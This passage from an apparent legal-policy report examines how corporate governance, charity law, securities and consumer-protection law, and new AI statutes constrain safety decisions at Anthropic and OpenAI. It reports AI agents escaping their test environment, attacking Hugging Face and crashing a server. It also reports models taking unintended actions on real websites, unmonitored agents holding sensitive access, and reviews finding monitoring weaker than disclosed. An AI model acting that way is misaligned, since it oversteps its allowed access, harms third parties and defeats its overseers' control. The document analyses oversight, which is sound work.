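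The trust held its majority for only a few weeks before letting it lapse for more than four months. During those months, Anthropic prepared to go public and rewrote the rules for its board. The trustees may have had trouble finding a good candidate without conflicts of interest, but if they had been worried about being outvoted, they would probably have treated the vacancy as urgent.

### Founder control at other developers

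Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX each hold a majority of the votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet. If Meta's board refused to release a model, Zuckerberg could replace every director who had voted against him. Anthropic's founders can directly replace only three directors, and at least four of the seven founders would normally have to agree. But Anthropic's Class F share keeps its 50.1% however little the founders own, so their control will last longer if they give their money away. Zuckerberg, Page and Brin lose votes as they sell or donate their special shares, which carry ten votes each. Among the leading American developers, only OpenAI, whose nonprofit Foundation chooses its directors,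 has anything comparable to Anthropic's trust.

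## Charitable duties and OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, chooses the directors of OpenAI's commercial arm. The Foundation's own directors must serve a charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take them to court if they don't. This duty has greatly affected OpenAI's structure, because both attorneys general opposed a plan that would have ended the charity's control. Its effect on which models OpenAI tests and releases is much harder to see.

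### What a charity's directors owe

The Foundation's directors have the same duties of care and loyalty as directors of a business, but owe them to the charity's purpose instead of stockholders. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court described a special duty to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets.

The difference matters most when an organization's purpose conflicts with its business. Even the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh stockholders' financial interests, but a charity has no stockholders. If a business owned by a charity starts to defeat the charity's purpose, the charity's directors may shrink, sell or close the business, and in an extreme case they are required to do so.

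Charity directors still have a lot of discretion. The court in *Oberly* said that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of charity directors' valid decisions any more than those of business directors. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Like Anthropic's stated purpose, it could support either delaying or releasing a powerful model. Charity law is much stricter about private gain, and courts would not give the same deference to a director who sold the charity's assets cheaply to a friend.

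A charitable trust is a set of assets that the law requires someone to use for a charitable purpose. It can arise when a donor gives money for a particular cause. California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects charities' assets under a statute cited in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI. The statute also covers out-of-state charities that do business in California, so both California and Delaware supervise OpenAI, even though Delaware law defines its directors' duties.

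### Why attorneys general do most of the enforcing

The law leaves attorneys general and the charity's own directors as the main enforcers of OpenAI's charitable purpose, because the charity might spend its money on lawyers if all of humanity could sue. Donors normally have no control over a gift once they have made it, although some can sue over a gift they made for a specific purpose.

Most other people can only ask an official to act. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), by OpenAI's lawyers, told Bonta that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". The petitioners had no vote on the outcome and no obvious way to appeal if Bonta agreed with the company.

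### From a charity to a business

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit arm that it controlled. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI told them that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that they should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". An investor who later lost money because of a safety delay would therefore have little basis to claim that the company had promised to put profit first.

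On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need the consent of any investor, including Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to the company.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

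No court reversed the dismissal, and it is doubtful that any would have. Helen Toner, one of the four, reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This was broadly right as a matter of charity law, because directors have no duty to preserve a business that defeats the charity's purpose. But OpenAI's staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the charity had no say. The directors could therefore reasonably think that giving in served the mission better than holding out.

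Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to control safety. A board with no lesser power must either tolerate a risky release or endanger the whole company. A power to delay one model is much easier to use.

### How the attorneys general changed the restructuring

In 2024, OpenAI planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October. Her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two attorneys general negotiated for several more months before agreeing not to object.

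This is the clearest case so far of a legal duty changing what a leading AI developer did. Jennings and Bonta got what they wanted without suing, probably because delay was expensive for OpenAI. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on such a restructuring.

The charity still lost its claim to all returns above the cap on investors' returns, because the restructuring removed that cap. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of advocacy groups, called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

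In return, the Foundation received a large stake in the new company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that, at the end of 2025, the stake comprised $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. This stake makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

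Such a large stake complicates the directors' duty because the restructuring gave the body that supervises OpenAI's safety a charitable reason to care about the company's share price. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. A 10% fall in the value of its OpenAI shares would cost it about $14 billion, more than 300 times as much. A director could sincerely argue that delaying a model would leave the charity with less to spend on curing diseases.

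### What OpenAI agreed to

California's memorandum, dated October 27, 2025, has 28 numbered paragraphs, and Delaware's terms are very similar. The table lists the terms that matter most for safety. Its last column relies mostly on a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), which checked the terms one by one in September 2026.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What has happened since |
| --- | --- | --- |
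| Control of the commercial board | The Foundation alone appoints directors, and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares | It still held the shares in September 2026 |
| Safety and Security Committee | The committee belongs to the Foundation and can demand safeguards or halt a release | Its chair testified to two formal delays |
| What commercial directors may consider | Only the mission, on safety and security issues | The clause is in the company's charter; the coalition doubts that the company follows it |
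| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must not sit on the commercial board | The second joined in September 2026 |
| Public reporting | The company reports on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | It had published no report by September 2026 |
| Warning to California | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission | No such change was public by September 2026 |

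The Foundation controls the company through special shares, and the memorandum does not prevent the Foundation's board from giving them up. California would presumably get notice first, since this would change who controls the company, but the state has no automatic veto. To block the move, Bonta would have to persuade a judge that giving up control breached the directors' charitable duty.

The terms also refer to OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A director who wants to stop racing a rival could therefore cite it. The promise would be hard to enforce because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough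 and careful enough. The coalition also notes that OpenAI has given little sign of how it now regards the promise.

### Whether the safety committee uses its power

Under the memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the commercial board and receives the same information as its directors.

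Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 partly answers this. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

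The committee exists to order delays like these, and few other developers have an outside body that can do so. But neither the reasons for the two delays nor their length is public. If managers don't resist the committee's requests, it may be because they respect the committee or because it only asks for things they can easily accept.

The committee also has few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial arm "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's committee can overrule the commercial arm on safety.

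Its expertise improved in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a research nonprofit in the same field. He sits on the committee and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. He can judge a worrying test result for himself, which Anthropic's trustees would probably find harder.

### The mission-only clause

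OpenAI's corporate charter bars its commercial directors from doing the balancing that an ordinary PBC's directors must do when they decide safety and security issues. Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter limit its board's usual powers.

If a three-month delay for safety tests would cost $5 billion in profit, Anthropic's directors would have to weigh the loss to stockholders, but OpenAI's would have to ignore it. The Foundation is also a stockholder, so the clause, read literally, bars OpenAI's directors from considering the charity's own loss too.

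A determined board could still get around the clause. For example, because OpenAI needs revenue to pay for computing power, the board could describe money as a means to the mission and approve an early release without mentioning stockholders.

The directors could also decide that a question is not a "safety and security" issue. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. It clearly covers halting a model that helps people make weapons, but it is less clear whether it covers a launch date, a testing team's budget or a contract that commits the company to rapid growth. Each of these can affect safety more than a single release decision.

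The wording of the mission also matters because directors may consider only the mission. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, says that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Jennings's office described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. A model that caused a catastrophe would not benefit humanity under either wording, so the change probably matters little in extreme cases, but it gives directors more discretion in less clear cases.

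A director who openly said they voted for a release to protect the share price would face a serious risk of personal liability. A court could treat this knowing violation of the charter as bad faith, which an exculpation clause would not cover. But proving bad faith would require evidence of the director's motive, and competent lawyers would keep any mention of it out of the minutes.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks the terms

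The California memorandum contains no penalties, and it ends only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta could ask that court to order OpenAI to comply, for example by giving the safety committee information that managers had withheld. He could also use a broken promise as evidence in a charity case against the Foundation's directors.

His promise not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If the company had hidden something important, he could in principle reopen the matter. That threat gets weaker every year, because a judge would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had relied on it to put in billions of dollars.

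Advocacy groups, users and employees are not parties to the agreement and normally could not enforce it. Investors might be able to sue over a breach of the company's charter, but would seldom have a reason to until something went wrong.

The Foundation could replace commercial directors who ignored the mission-only clause. However, nine of its eleven directors also sit on the commercial board, so most of them would be judging their own conduct. The memorandum requires directors on both boards to take annual training in their duties. This may help a director who is confused about which duty applies, but it can't do much for one who owes loyalty to two organizations with conflicting interests.

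### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable duties as a donor. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and others, and two claims went to the jury:

- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk said he had given the money for a charitable purpose, and that OpenAI's leaders had used it to build a business for private profit.
- **Unjust enrichment.** He said the defendants had kept gains that in fairness did not belong to them.

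The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk sought $134 billion, while Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, gives $150 billion. Even the lower figure is about 3,500 times what he donated, because he was claiming the defendants' alleged gains and not just a refund. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

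The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind her. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late.

Musk had three years to bring his charitable trust claim and two to bring his unjust enrichment claim, according to The AI Report's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI on Statute of Limitations*. He filed the case in August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrongs before August 2021. For the unjust enrichment claim, the cutoff was August 2022. OpenAI had announced its profit-making arm and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019.

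Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. The jurors had answered only the questions about timing and had not decided whether Musk's allegations were true. Musk insisted afterward that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had stolen a charity and that the only question was "WHEN they did it". He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

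No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders breached their charitable duties. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, doubts that one ever will in this case. An appeals court that sided with Musk on timing would probably have to send the rest of the case back for another trial.

The verdict also does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. California's attorney general has ten years to bring most claims to recover charitable assets, so Bonta or a successor could still sue over some events that Musk sued over too late. Bonta would have to explain why he had earlier agreed to the restructuring.

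The trial did reveal information an attorney general could use. *OpenAI Report Card* uses trial records to argue that OpenAI's leaders have conflicts of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman reportedly has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

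Deals involving a conflict of interest can be lawful if the people with the conflict disclose it and leave the decision to others. Courts are used to judging such deals and can do so without taking a view about AI. An attorney general who wanted to use charity law against OpenAI's leaders would probably find a conflict of interest easier to prove than a reckless release.

### What the attorneys general have done since

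In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The coalition's review describes several earlier warnings. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

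The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped because OpenAI had not released the models involved. But its broader authority also covers development, and the decision to resume testing looks like a safety and security issue under any interpretation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether managers told the committee about the warnings. Without being told, the committee could hardly have used its approval right. If managers did tell it, its members had a chance to stop the tests and did not take it.

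Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Neither claim depends on charity law or on the 2025 agreement. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

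There are good tactical reasons for this choice. The unfair competition law carries penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), while the memorandum carries none. Attorney General Bonta also does not have to prove what any director knew or what OpenAI's mission requires. Still, after spending a year negotiating special terms for OpenAI's safety decisions, he responded to a serious safety failure by relying on laws that apply to almost any business.

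The dispute also casts doubt on how much information Bonta can get under the terms. OpenAI had agreed that its senior managers would meet his office every quarter and that it would provide timely information about its operations, but Bonta accuses the company of frustrating his investigation and of answering subpoenas largely with material that was already public. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but Bonta says it admitted to more than 80.

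There is no public sign that Jennings has taken OpenAI to court, or that either official has asked a judge to enforce the 2025 terms. They may have pressed the company in private. Christiano's appointment came five days after news of Bonta's investigation, but the Foundation already had to appoint a second separate director by late October, so the timing is weak evidence of private pressure.

### What a public offering would change

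In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. An offering would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that can vote for directors, so public investors would probably have no say over the board.

Investors could still sue. An investor who objected to an expensive safety delay would have an especially weak case, because the charter forbids directors from considering her financial loss. An investor who objected to a reckless release would have a stronger case than she would at Anthropic. She would not have to show that the directors had balanced competing interests absurdly, only that they had considered money when they should not have. She would still need evidence that they had considered it.

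A public listing would probably do more to change the pressures that brought Altman back in 2023. Employees could sell their shares at any time and would see daily how much a delay had cost them. The Foundation's directors would see the value of their charity, the country's largest, rise and fall with the same share price.

Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a public offering. The company has not published that contract, so outsiders cannot check whether managers could end or narrow it. Going public might settle the question, because OpenAI would have to file its charter and its most important contracts, as Anthropic had to file its trust agreement.

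## What companies must tell investors and the public about safety

Securities law bars companies from misleading people who buy their stock, and consumer-protection law bars them from misleading customers. Anthropic's exposure to investor lawsuits grew sharply when it listed its shares in November 2026, and OpenAI's would too if it went public.

Disclosure duties require a company to be truthful about safety, but they don't require it to be safe. If a developer releases a model and openly admits that its safety staff think the model could cause severe harm, it has misled nobody, even if the release is reckless. But a developer that falsely claims outside experts tested its model may have broken the law, even if the model is harmless. Disclosure rules therefore make a company safer mainly when its leaders would rather fix a problem than admit to it.

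### Statements to investors

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement a company files before selling stock to the public. If the statement contains an important falsehood, or omits a fact that readers need to avoid being misled, people who bought the registered shares can recover their losses without showing that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the stock can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot use that defense.

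Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share. If the share price halved and buyers proved that the registration statement had misled them, the company could owe them up to about $47 billion, minus any part of the drop that it could show had other causes. That is almost 200 times the settlement of the oversight claim against Boeing's directors.

For later statements, investors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under a 1934 statute. The rule can cover an annual report, a blog post or an interview. Investors must prove that the speaker lied or was reckless about the truth, that they relied on the statement, and that it cost them money.

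A company does not have to reveal everything it knows. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b)'s ban on misleading statements, but that half-truths can. A developer is therefore usually safe under this rule if it publishes no test results, but it risks liability if it boasts about the tests its model passed and leaves out an important one it failed.

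Statements about safety can be expensive for a company, as they were for Massey after the explosion at its mine. Stockholders sued under federal securities law, alleging that the company had called safety a priority while publishing injury rates that were too low. A court let the case continue in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. The settlement compensated investors for the fall in the share price and did not go to the miners' families.

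### Checkable claims and vague optimism

A false statement matters legally only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when an event may never happen, courts should weigh how likely it is against how large it would be. An unlikely AI disaster can easily be material under this test. A 1% chance of an accident that would wipe out a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $15 billion, about two years of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

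Courts also dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, which lawyers call puffery, because they think no sensible investor relies on them. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that an insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance were puffery. "We take safety extremely seriously" would probably be puffery too. A company's claim that it runs its bioweapons filter on every conversation is different, because someone can check it against the company's records.

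That example resembles a real problem. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this screening from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's disclosure, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Telling investors during those months that the filters covered all use would have been false, but a plaintiff suing under Rule 10b-5 would still have had to show that somebody knew it was false or was reckless.

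Risk ratings are harder to classify because they are mostly opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. An investor who reads that a company believes its models pose a low risk will assume it has investigated properly. If the company knew that its main monitoring tool did not work, she could reasonably feel deceived, even if its executives honestly believed the rating.

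### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

The prospectus is the part of the registration statement written for buyers. Anthropic's includes more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. They cover the "existential risks to humanity" posed by advanced AI and the difficulty stockholders may have replacing directors and managers.

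On the cover, Anthropic also told buyers that it has a duty to balance their financial interests against other interests. Mowshowitz discusses the company's position on profit under the heading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". He complains, though, that the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, as an ordinary technical matter.

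He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems. The company has thus told investors that it may give up some profit for its mission, and that falling behind in a dangerous kind of research could ruin it. Investors would have trouble claiming that a costly delay or a rushed release surprised them.

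Such warnings protect the company because a buyer who sues after a disaster must identify something misleading. If the prospectus described that sort of disaster, the company's lawyers can cite the warning in its defense. Judges have long held that specific warnings can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. In 1995, Congress added a similar protection for forecasts by listed companies, but it does not cover initial public offerings.

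These disclosure duties do not require a company to change what it builds. Anthropic could have written what it did about existential risk without running any more safety tests. The SEC's staff can ask for clearer disclosure, but the agency does not decide whether a business is too dangerous to sell stock.

A warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California let investors' lawsuit over the warning continue, and the Supreme Court later left that ruling in place.

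A company about to sell stock therefore has a strong reason to report known incidents. On October 9, 2026, less than three weeks before it filed its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. It is not publicly known whether the offering influenced the timing, but a prospectus that described such behavior as hypothetical would have exposed the company to a lawsuit.

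The same law lets a cautious board delay a finished model for as long as it likes, provided the company is honest about the delay. If directors have decided to delay the model by six months, officers cannot tell investors that the launch is on schedule.

### Statements to customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so deception is easier to establish than securities fraud.

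Only the FTC can enforce that statute, however, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its main way of getting money back for consumers. The FTC often settles for an order that governs the company's future conduct, typically for 20 years. Violating such an order can be expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order.

States have similar laws, which their attorneys general and often consumers can enforce. In 2002, for example, the California Supreme Court held that Nike could face a false advertising claim over press releases and letters defending the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, because such statements could count as commercial speech. An AI company's blog post about its safety testing might count too. But since 2004, private plaintiffs in California have had to show that they lost money, which may be difficult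 for a subscriber who got a working chatbot.

The ban on unfair practices comes closer to a duty to be safe, because a company can break it without saying anything false. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency has used this test against businesses with careless data security, including the hotel company Wyndham. It could try the same argument against a developer whose models break into people's accounts. A case based on a speculative injury, such as a future catastrophe, would be much harder to prove.

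### Weakening a published safety framework

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company explained that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrow its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. It relies on regular risk reports, a safety roadmap, external reviews and recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors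 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic has kept changing the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes.

Other developers had already made their promises conditional on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

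Whether a changed commitment counts as deception depends mostly on what the company was telling people at the time.

| What the company does | Likely legal position |
| --- | --- |
| It announces a weaker framework, then releases a model under it | Usually lawful |
| It breaks its framework while still claiming to follow it | The strongest case for deception |
| It publishes a commitment that it already plans to drop | Deceptive, but hard to prove without internal documents |
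| It weakens the framework but leaves the old promise on its sales pages | Probably deceptive to customers who rely on those pages |

Anthropic's revision in February looks like the lawful case at the top of the table. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version and called the policy a "voluntary framework", and Firstpost quotes the company as saying it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". Openly dropping a promise like this is legally much safer than quietly failing to keep it. The policy had also allowed the board to amend it from the start.

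Many people still felt misled. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The commenter said they presented it as an explicit commitment for which outsiders should hold Anthropic accountable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

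This complaint seems fair but legally weak. Private remarks to a critic are not advertising, and the critic may not have bought anything because of them. An early investor or business customer who relied on the promise to pause would have a better claim, but even they would usually have to show that Anthropic did not mean the promise when it made it, since changing one's mind later is not fraud.

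A company that weakens its framework because a nearly finished model would fail the old version can admit that competition was the reason. If it instead tells investors or customers that new research has shown the old threshold to be too strict, and no such research exists, the explanation could be deceptive even though the change itself was lawful. California's SB 53 adds separate duties to publish a framework and follow it.

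### Whether companies will promise less

Disclosure law gives companies an incentive to avoid precise safety promises. Such a promise can be used as evidence against the company, while a vague one is probably puffery and silence is often lawful. A lawyer reviewing the next version of a safety framework would have good reason to replace "we will pause" with "we aim to manage risk responsibly".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic supplemented its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework". Calvin objects that the framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei defended both the framework and the revised policy as necessary for flexibility.

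But Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because of competition, and nothing public suggests that liability was the main cause. So far, the company has become less willing to commit itself to future action, but not obviously less willing to disclose embarrassing past failures. Its August report disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapons filters. It also disclosed, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

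### What METR found in the withheld evidence

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's public statements with what it knows privately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a chance to do so with the August risk report. Anthropic had raised its public estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

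Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR got much more access for two reviews it published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

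That explanation is somewhat persuasive, because publishing all of the evidence could make the public less safe if it helped rivals build dangerous systems faster. But a company would also want to keep the same evidence secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

The difference between the two versions of the report would probably not amount to securities fraud. Anthropic's rating was an opinion, METR broadly agreed with it, and readers knew that the public version was incomplete. Investors could also read METR's three reviews before the shares began trading on November 19. An investor's best argument would rely on *Omnicare*. If the published evidence made the monitoring look better than the withheld examples did, the omission may have been misleading about the basis for the rating. The investor would still have to connect the report to her purchase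 and show that the difference was material.

In this case, the public could learn more through METR's terms than through disclosure law. For the November reviews, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Securities law gives ordinary investors no comparable right to learn what a company has left out of a voluntary safety report.

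### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can demand such evidence without the company's permission. It began an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026, and on October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands and said they concerned potential consumer-protection violations.

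*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. With all of these, its lawyers could compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

*FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* describes an earlier FTC demand that OpenAI hand over its public statements about its products' abilities, limits and risks, and any research on how consumers understood them. That investigation is not known to have led to a lawsuit.

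On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its stock to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi (2026) suggests in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that this seemed to support the company's warning in its prospectus that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence is mixed, because the agency made similar demands of people at other AI companies, which it did not name. Anthropic also warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

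The FTC had not announced a complaint against or settlement with either company by early December 2026. But a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its first demands, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

If the FTC found a claim deceptive, the company could solve part of the problem by no longer making it, but the agency could ask for more in a settlement. In data-security cases, it has often required companies to run a security program and pay for regular outside assessments of it. A similar order could legally require an AI developer to have the safeguards it had falsely claimed to have.

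## Safety laws written for AI developers

Securities and consumer-protection laws mostly punish developers for misleading people about their safeguards. Three newer laws deal with the safeguards themselves: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers the most capable general-purpose models.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The two American laws require a company to publish a safety plan, follow it, tell the truth about it and report serious incidents, but they leave most of the plan's content to the company. The European law also requires developers to reduce serious risks, and regulators can take a model off the market. However, the law may not apply to models a company is still testing.

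### What each law requires

SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments.

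The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The statute also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

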